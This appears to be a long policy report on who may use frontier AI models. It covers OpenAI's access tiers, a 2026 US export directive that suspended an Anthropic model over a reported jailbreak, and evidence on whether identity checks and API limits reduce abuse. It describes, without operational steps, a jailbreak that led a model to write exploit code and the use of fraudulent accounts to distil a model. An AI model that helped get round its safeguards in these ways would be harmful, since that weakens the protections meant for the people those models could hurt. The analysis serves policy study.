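OpenAI publishes a table of what each tier allows. Leaving out GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only existing users can still reach, it comes to this:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
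| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception in the second row is for people with Blue access whose organisation is approved for Red. They get fewer refusals on those three models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

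A security analyst who has only Blue access and wants to study a piece of malware meets fewer refusals than the public does on GPT-5.6 Sol, but gets the same access as any other customer on GPT-6.2 Astra. To get more from Astra, the analyst needs an employer with Red approval. Neither tier takes effect until an administrator switches it on, and some refusals remain even in Red.

### Whether access widens as models age

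At first sight the table suggests that it does, since the models that Blue relaxes are mostly older and the newest ones need Red. OpenAI also said, when it introduced organisation verification in 2025, that models requiring the check might later become available without it (Business Standard, 2025). In May 2026 it expected access to its cyber models to broaden as its verification methods improved.

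Capability explains better than age why Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and Luna but not, in most cases, on GPT-6 Astra, which is older. OpenAI launched Astra at the start of September, first to organisations in Daybreak and then to the public, but kept its strongest hacking abilities for a few trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Two cheaper GPT-6 models, evidently Sol and Luna, followed on 22 September (Riley, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, 2026).

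The table also shows only one moment, so it can't show whether access to a model has widened, which would require the same model to move to an easier tier. None of the models in the first row is known to have done so. GPT-5.5 was open to ordinary Trusted Access members within two weeks of its release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was part of Blue from the start. OpenAI has closed GPT-5.5-Cyber, the oldest of the specialised models still in use, to new users and will remove it from the API in February 2027.

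Blue access covers more models than it used to, but it no longer relaxes the safeguards on OpenAI's newest general model. In August, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) described Blue as access to its "frontier general-purpose models", with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Red as access to models trained specially for cybersecurity. At that time, Blue relaxed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the newest general model. It does not relax them on GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest now, so Blue members who want fewer refusals from Astra also need Red.

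Anthropic's record better supports the view that access widens, though not because the models got older. In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By October an individual with a paid account could apply for one and might get an answer in two days. That person gets a newer model than the Glasswing members started with, but under tighter safeguards, so the two kinds of access are not equivalent. Anthropic said in June that the obstacle to wider release was making safeguards strong and precise enough. It opened access as it built better classifiers and found ways to check who was asking for access.

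OpenAI did much the same with GPT-3 in 2021, when it replaced the waiting list with filters. Anderljung and Hazell predict that a company should relax its restrictions as its screening improves. The pattern fits their prediction better than the idea that a model becomes safe after a fixed period. Competition probably also leads companies to relax restrictions, because withholding a model protects fewer people and loses more sales once a rival offers something similar.

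GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already replaced with a newer version, will be a good test. If OpenAI lets anyone with Blue use it with fewer refusals while GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red, that would be the first clear case in Daybreak of a model becoming easier to use as it aged.

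## How the US government came to influence who may use the strongest models

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their models. That summer the US government barred groups of people from using two of Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model, and wrote a secret review process. Congress had passed no law setting up such a process. An executive order, company statements and testimony to Congress document part of what happened, but some of the most important claims come from unnamed sources.

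### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and officials would choose those partners together. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days end when the partners get the model.

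The order also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs before they can be sold. PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to BGR's comparison of the two versions, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

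On paper, then, the government could help choose a model's first users only if the developer agreed.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

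Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, as Just Security explains. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

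#### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that night because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States. Asking for passports would not have been enough either, because the rule exempted permanent residents, so someone with a Brazilian passport might still have been allowed to use the models.

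Customers who used the models through an API were even harder to sort. Suppose an American bank has built Fable into a tool that 2,000 employees use. Every request arrives with the bank's API key, so Anthropic can't tell whether a US citizen or an Indian engineer on a work visa typed it. Some requests come from automated programs. The bank could check its staff, but not in ninety minutes. Like the payment company that drops 10,000 customers to avoid one criminal, Anthropic excluded everyone because it couldn't identify the people it had to exclude.

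#### What the government feared, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department restricted foreigners of every nationality, even though the rule it cited was about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico also reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are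 back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic did not mention any such request in its two main statements on the affair.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if every model with such a weakness had to be withdrawn, no leading company could release anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had not mentioned that code in its first statement. However, it found that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

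Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those that other public models posed, O'Brien reported.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the directive before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. He said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. For the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing models.

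According to Anthropic, though, CAISI's researchers had tested both Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government may have had other evidence, but it has not published its evaluation. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do.

#### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis was also doubtful. Fable's users send questions and get answers but never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that merely being able to access a technology does not count as receiving it. The department could reply that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities by distillation. But its rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt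 finished software, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's position at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That reasoning would better justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking every foreigner. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such use. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

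### The return of the two models

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The version with fewer safeguards came back before the one meant for the public. That makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could check a list of organisations but not the whole public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments in exchange. In its own published list, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

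It also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier blocked more harmless requests too, especially in routine coding and debugging. Since weaker models could already do what it blocked, honest programmers probably lost more than attackers did.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day that Mythos partly returned, but released it only to a small group. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit after seeing the model's abilities. It said this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

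It is less clear how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government, but O'Brien reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers. Telling officials who will get a model is different from needing their permission, but OpenAI would have found it hard to ignore an objection two weeks after Anthropic had lost both its models.

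The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, so OpenAI's bet paid off.

Kessler made the pressure explicit at the July hearing, when Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. A request needs no legal force if its recipients fear the consequences of refusing, as with the FDIC's list of high-risk merchants during Operation Choke Point.

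### Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that organisations, including the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, would now need government approval to get access to the strongest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treats this as already in effect, while Quartz (2026) more cautiously describes it as a move the administration was making.

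In reply, a White House official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not approve releases of AI models. The report could still be true, because the government could approve a company's partners without approving the release of its model.

The executive order supports only part of CNBC's account. It calls for a clearinghouse to find, confirm and repair flaws, but gives it no role in choosing who may use a model. A separate section lets officials choose trusted partners only together with the developer. The unnamed sources therefore described a power that the order does not grant.

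The strongest evidence of a continuing government role came in October, when Anthropic said it would review each application for its highest cyber tier with the US government. That tier covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. Anthropic's rules do not show whether the government can veto an applicant, and they are not evidence that ordinary customers face a similar review.

### The August framework

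The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June was ready for companies to see on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting about it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the review and had not done so by 10 September.

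Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through unnamed people whom officials or companies had briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. Several officials share the review, so no single office is responsible for it. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who uses it. Even the developer's employees have limited access.

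The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which spares their makers a review and may help some of them catch up with the leaders. But smaller and open-source developers told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Some did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. A hospital choosing between two models might well pick the reviewed one, although a review of hacking ability would not test how well either model handled patients' records.

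The exclusion also limits what the framework can achieve, because a month's review of an American model does not affect the open-weight models of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Officials worry about these models because they are close behind the leading American ones and anyone can download them.

In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some tests may have to stay classified, but that is a weak reason to hide which models the framework covers and how the government chooses trusted partners.

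### What has changed since September

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

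In early December the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will form a team to monitor safety and hire an auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These promises cover how companies manage their models, not who may use them, so they don't change the government's informal influence over access.

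Several proposals in Congress would give that influence a legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create an AI regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which has backers in both parties, would set no binding federal safety standards.
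- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

As Transformer describes them, these proposals regulate whether a model may be released more than who may use it. A regulator that can block a release can still influence who uses the model by permitting its release only to reviewed customers. The Remote Access Security Act addresses users more directly because it concerns foreigners' remote access.

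Trahan wants AI oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". This will help only if the law also requires the regulator to publish its rules and explain its decisions, because the Commerce Department is already a civilian agency and it sent the secret letter of 12 June.

### The case for government control

A company that releases a model keeps the revenue, while other people bear most of the harm if someone uses it to attack a hospital or a bank. The company therefore has reason to release the model sooner than is good for everyone else and to judge its own safeguards generously. The government may also know things the company doesn't, such as which foreign groups are planning attacks and which systems are weakest.

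Access was already restricted before the government stepped in. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and a water company it left out had no right to an explanation. Voters can at least hold an elected government accountable for such choices.

Anthropic accepts much of this. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In June, the company complained that it had received no such protection.

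### The case against it

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the present arrangement "de facto licensing" that Congress never authorised, and thinks it especially dangerous under a president with a record of retaliating against opponents. Anthropic had reason to worry about retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. But Anthropic was not the only target, since the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a model too. Because the government published no standard, outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair to give Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

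Delay can also do harm. A company that has to wait a month for the best model finds fewer of its own security flaws in that time, while attackers can use whatever foreign models are available. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on the day of CNBC's report about Gold Eagle, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Even Sacks, who had defended the June directive, warned that America could lose the AI race by getting bogged down in rules that others would ignore.

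The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. This argument is more convincing for open-weight models than for Fable, because Anthropic runs Fable on computers it controls. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, though it couldn't cut off only the people the government had named.

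### A procedure that would meet the objections

Publishing the standard would answer the complaint that officials act arbitrarily. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one for jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same things. The companies should not score jailbreaks of their own models. CAISI or an independent laboratory could do the scoring and publish the result, while keeping dangerous details and the test questions secret.

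In an emergency, the government may need to act before completing a full review. A law could let it issue an order that expires after, say, 14 days unless an independent panel upholds it. Officials would have to give the company written reasons at the start, which Anthropic did not get in June, and apply the same test to any rival model with similar abilities.

The law could also require the narrowest order that deals with the danger. In June the government could have told Anthropic to block Amazon's technique by a certain date, or to limit Fable's cybersecurity functions to reviewed users until it blocked the technique. Either order would have left most customers with a working model. The Commerce Department can write more careful rules when it takes the time. Its November rule on renting out advanced chips has a published threshold and a grace period.

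If officials help choose who gets a model first, applicants need published criteria, a reason for any refusal, and a way to appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker. A small security firm could then find out whether it had failed a background check or had not been invited.

None of this would stop anyone from downloading a Chinese open-weight model. The government should therefore compare each new American model with the best one people can already download, and end its review early when the new model adds little.

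## Whether the restrictions reduced the abuse

If a company restricted access to stop abuse, the abuse should have fallen afterwards, but the result doesn't prove the motive either way. A rule made for commercial reasons can also stop spammers, and a company may sincerely try to stop abuse and fail. But if a company keeps a costly restriction for years without any sign that it works, it becomes harder to believe that abuse was the reason.

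Abuse can also decline on one platform without declining much overall. Suppose a platform with 1,000 spammers starts checking identities, and 300 give up, 500 move to a rival, and 200 carry on with borrowed identities. The platform can report 80% fewer spammers, although only 30% of them have stopped spamming. If the remaining 200 each send five times as many messages as before, the platform's users get as much spam as they did before the checks.

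### A test of identity checks

The best controlled evidence on identity checks concerns firms that set up companies for other people. Criminals use shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and own property. If nobody recorded who controls such a company, police who trace stolen money to it cannot trace it any further. International standards require that authorities be able to find the real owner. In practice, their ability to do so depends on whether the firm that sold the company checked the buyer's identity.

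Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms did this in *Global Shell Games* by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 of them in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company and asked about the price and the required identity documents. The ordinary client came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A second kind of client came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government purchasing, which should have suggested corruption. A third worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen, a combination that international guidelines treat as a terrorism risk. The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the client's profile.

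Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. These are the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms:

| Response | Ordinary client | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refusal | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Certified photo identification required | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
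| Weaker identification required | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

The client who looked corrupt got fewer replies, but was just as likely as the ordinary client to be offered an anonymous company. Firms also asked this client for certified documents less often, which especially worried Findley and colleagues, but most of that difference comes from firms that never replied. Among firms that replied, 34% asked the ordinary client for certified documents and 33% asked the corrupt-looking one. Firms therefore seem to have ignored the warning signs rather than relaxed their checks.

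The terrorism profile made more difference, cutting the chance of an anonymous offer by more than a third. Even so, a client with that profile would have needed to email only 18 or 19 firms, on average, to get one, compared with 11 for the corrupt-looking client. When so many firms sell the same thing, a customer refused by one usually goes to another, so a check works only if nearly all firms carry it out.

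Checks worked in some places. A client would have needed to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an anonymous company, but only eight in rich countries. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. The United States did not license them, and only ten replies from the separate sample of 1,722 American firms asked for certified documents. Mentioning that the US tax authority enforced the rules cut those firms' anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6%, but mentioning only the international standard made no clear difference. Firms seem to respond more to the threat of a penalty than to knowing the rule.

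Stricter rules over the following decade brought no visible improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the first experiment with a repeat in 2020 and 2021. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so the small changes may mean little.

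In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman asked internationally connected banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies. The banks barely distinguished risky customers from safe ones and took little notice of how much money the customer offered. This fits poorly with the idea that a company weighs a customer's value against the expected loss. The paper suggests that banks may simply follow routines.

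The researchers did not complete any purchases of shell companies in these experiments, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The experiments also measured whether firms carried out the checks, not how much crime the checks prevented.

### How much criminal money the rules intercept

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) tried to measure the effect on crime more directly by comparing the money that authorities recover with what criminals earn. According to his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), criminals generate an estimated $3 trillion a year, and the rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, which is over $100 for every dollar intercepted.

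Pol concedes in his abstract, reproduced in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, that the data behind these figures are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive. The estimate of total criminal earnings is necessarily rough, because criminals do not report them. But even if criminals earned a tenth as much as Pol assumes, the interception rate would still be only 1%.

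The more serious objection is that Pol does not count deterrence. If criminals would have earned $3.3 trillion a year without the rules, then the rules prevented $300 billion of criminal earnings, about as much as compliance costs, but his interception rate would still be 0.1%. His measure also misses cases in which bank records helped convict someone but no money was recovered. In *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), Pol himself had described the share of criminal money seized as an interim proxy for whether the policy works.

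The rules might still be justified if they deter laundering, but the evidence that they do is poor. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) describes a review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter that found no evidence that the laws had deterred laundering. Even substantial deterrence would be hard to detect, partly because governments never set a measurable target for reducing crime, as Pol complains. Pol's ratio therefore doesn't prove that the rules fail, but after 30 years and such large costs, their defenders should be able to offer better evidence that they work.

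### Text messages and malware on Android

Google's limits on which apps could read texts and call logs cut the number of apps with access to this data by 98%, according to *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020). Ahn was a product manager at Google, and the figure is the company's own.

The 98% drop measures access rather than abuse. If 10,000 apps could read texts and 50 of them stole login codes, the number with access could fall to 200 and still include all 50. That is unlikely, because Google reviewed the reasons for access, but the figure alone doesn't rule it out. The drop does show that far fewer developers could misuse people's texts if they later turned dishonest or criminals broke into their systems.

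The security company ESET (2019) gives better evidence of a benefit. It wrote that the limits had stopped malicious apps from using these permissions to steal login codes. But in June 2019, three months after the date ESET gives for the limits, it found apps imitating a Turkish cryptocurrency exchange that got the codes by asking for permission to read notifications, where an incoming text usually appears in full.

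This is displacement within a single platform, but on a tiny scale. One of the apps had just over 50 users when ESET reported it, and another had fewer. Trend Micro, another security company, described apps on Google Play that posed as photo editors and read codes sent by text message to put charges on the victim's phone bill. These cases prove that criminals could get around the limits, but not how many did or whether the new methods stole as many codes as the old one.

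Some criminals may instead have moved outside Google Play, where the limits did not apply. According to WeLiveSecurity (2020), Google's scanner blocked 1.9 billion installations of malware from other sources in 2019, up from 1.6 billion in each of the previous two years. These are again Google's own figures, and better scanning or more phones could also explain the rise.

### Bots on Twitter and Reddit

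Independent researchers have better data on Twitter, at least until mid-2023. Elon Musk promised to "defeat the spam bots" before he bought the company in October 2022, and later cited bots as a reason to charge for the API. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk’s leadership*, examined English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They looked for groups of accounts that behaved suspiciously alike, for example by using the same series of hashtags or reposting the same messages. These accounts posted about as much after the purchase as before it.

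The researchers also ran a bot-detection tool on 100 random accounts from before the purchase and 100 from after it. The later accounts looked more like bots on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to accounts that posted often. The number of active bots may therefore have risen without bots producing more posts. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) had also found no overall fall in bot scores in the first two months.

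This is fairly good evidence that Musk had not kept his promise by June 2023, but it is a weak test of the API charge's effect. Only the last two or three months of the data come after the new prices, and Musk made many other changes at the same time, including large cuts to the staff who dealt with abuse. Hickey and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the trends.

Some evidence suggests that an earlier API change did reduce bots. *Social media bots influence political news coverage*, a preliminary draft by Singh (2024), examines 382 members of the US Congress around a change in November 2022 that made bots harder to run. Members whose posts had attracted many bots lost followers afterwards, while comparable figures from Facebook and Instagram showed no such decline. But many people left Twitter after Musk bought it, so some of the lost followers may have been human. Even if they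 were bots, inflating a politician's following is only one kind of abuse, so the result need not contradict the study by Hickey and colleagues.

The API prices also made it harder to tell whether they had reduced abuse. Hickey and colleagues lost their access to the API during the study and had to reduce their sampling from 25 minutes of posts a day to five. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) argues that researchers cannot reliably check their detection methods without up-to-date data from X. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found over 1,200 bot accounts spreading false stories in a million posts, but that number cannot show whether bot activity fell without an earlier count made in the same way.

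A simple before-and-after comparison, such as 2021 against 2024, would overstate how much Reddit's API charges reduced bot activity. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) traced the activity of 3,389 accounts that users had identified as bots. The number of active bots began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced the charges. When the charges began in July 2023, new posts by these bots dropped almost to zero and then partly recovered.

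Most of the bots in the study were helpful, so the decline was not mainly a fall in abuse either. The study included only accounts with at least ten user votes on whether they were good or bad, and malicious bots often disappear before they collect that many. The study therefore shows that the charges disrupted bots, at least briefly, but not that they reduced spam.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

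Anthropic has described large-scale evasion of its ban on customers in China or under Chinese ownership. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect material for training their own models. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax.

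According to Anthropic, the companies used services that resold access to Claude. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The companies averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A usage limit per account low enough to stop the copying would therefore have hindered many honest customers.

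All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Anthropic said it had identified the three companies from technical records and, in some cases, with help from other firms. TechInformed reported that none of the three had publicly responded when it published its article.

The account shows that Anthropic's rules did not keep out determined companies with money to spend. The rules may still have limited the abuse, because the companies might have collected far more if they could have signed up openly. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for start-ups, educational accounts and security research programmes, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

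Anthropic published this before it introduced its identity policy in June and its three cybersecurity tiers in October, so the episode can't show whether either works. Identity checks should hinder copying more than hacking. Someone who needs 20,000 accounts has to find many people willing to lend their documents, or a supply of good forgeries, while a hacker may need only one account.

### What data would settle the question

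A company could test a restriction by applying it to a random half of new accounts and comparing abuse in the two halves. This would separate the restriction's effect from the effects of changes in cryptocurrency prices, user numbers or the company's detection. The company would need to check a random sample of activity in both groups, because if it counted only the abuse it caught, better detection would look like more abuse.

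Such a trial would still miss abuse that moved to other services, which is easier to detect from victims' losses. Google's identity rule for Android developers offers a good chance to study this, because it applied in four countries before the rest of the world. If banks in these countries and their neighbours published monthly losses from malicious apps, researchers could see whether losses fell first where the rule applied first. The comparison will be much more informative once the rule covers apps from websites and messages.

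For American text messages, the most useful figure would be complaints per million texts before and after September 2023, when Twilio began blocking all unregistered texts. Researchers would need to count texts from registered business numbers separately from texts sent from ordinary phones or through internet messaging apps. If complaints fell for the business numbers and rose by the same amount elsewhere, registration would have moved the spam to other channels without reducing it.

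AI companies could publish the number of serious misuse cases they find per million requests, separately for verified and unverified users, and the number of approved users they later remove for such misuse. OpenAI's figures on how often each version of GPT-5.6 answers advanced hacking requests measure the model's behavior, not how often people misuse it. Outside auditors would have to check the misuse figures, since a company that sells trusted access benefits from reporting that the program works.

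Investigators of real attacks could supply the rest of the evidence by recording which model the attackers used and how they got access to it. Even if attackers switched from restricted models to open-weight ones, the restrictions would have helped if the attackers then did less damage. If they did just as much damage, the restrictions would have protected the companies' reputations more than the public.

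## Who bore the cost

Almost every restriction harms honest users, whether or not it reduces abuse. The harm is easier to find than the benefits because people who lose access complain, while people spared an attack usually don't know it. But most of those who complain want their access back, so a count or a controlled comparison is better evidence than an open letter, and only a few of the affected groups have that kind of evidence.

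### Researchers

When Facebook restricted its APIs in April 2018, it disabled programs that social scientists used for collecting public posts. Bastos and Walker name five of them, including netvizz, whose developer, Bernhard Rieder, had written in 2013 about how much data Facebook let apps take. Researchers could still collect posts by hand, but that was too slow to produce a representative sample of what people say about an election or a protest. They could also scrape the site, but that broke Facebook's rules.

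Bruns and other academics (2018) argued in *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* that Facebook's restrictions endangered the work of thousands of social scientists. They expected that platforms, if they chose which researchers got access, would favour well-known universities for the good publicity and avoid critics. In 2013, Twitter accepted six of more than 1,300 applications for free data.

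The letter contains predictions by people who stood to lose from the restrictions, not a measurement of how much research stopped. Bruns also argued that platforms can trust universities because unethical work would ruin a researcher's career. Aleksandr Kogan of Cambridge is a counterexample, although he collected Facebook data through his own company. A university post is therefore weak evidence that a project is safe. Bruns's other condition, that an ethics board or data protection authority approve and monitor the work, matters more.

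In June 2019 Facebook "paused" parts of Graph Search, which let people search the network's posts and other content in detail. *Amid privacy firestorm, Facebook curbs research tool* (Lever, 2019) reports that investigators had used it to track suspected war criminals and human traffickers. Privacy activists had warned that stalkers could use it too. An investigator and a stalker might type the same search, so Facebook could not have told them apart by screening queries. It could have let vetted investigators keep the tool, but it said only that it was talking to a few researchers about how they used it. Lever names no investigation that failed as a result, so the size of the loss is unknown.

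Bastos and Walker noted in 2018 that Twitter was vastly overrepresented in research because it was easier to study than Facebook. Many researchers therefore depended on it when Elon Musk ended free access in 2023. Since 2021, approved academics had been able to collect 10 million tweets a month for free. Under the new prices, 1 million tweets a month cost $5,000.

In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers at Reuters' request, who reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to reply, and some of the stalled projects may have resumed. The survey is therefore better evidence that the damage occurred than of how common it was.

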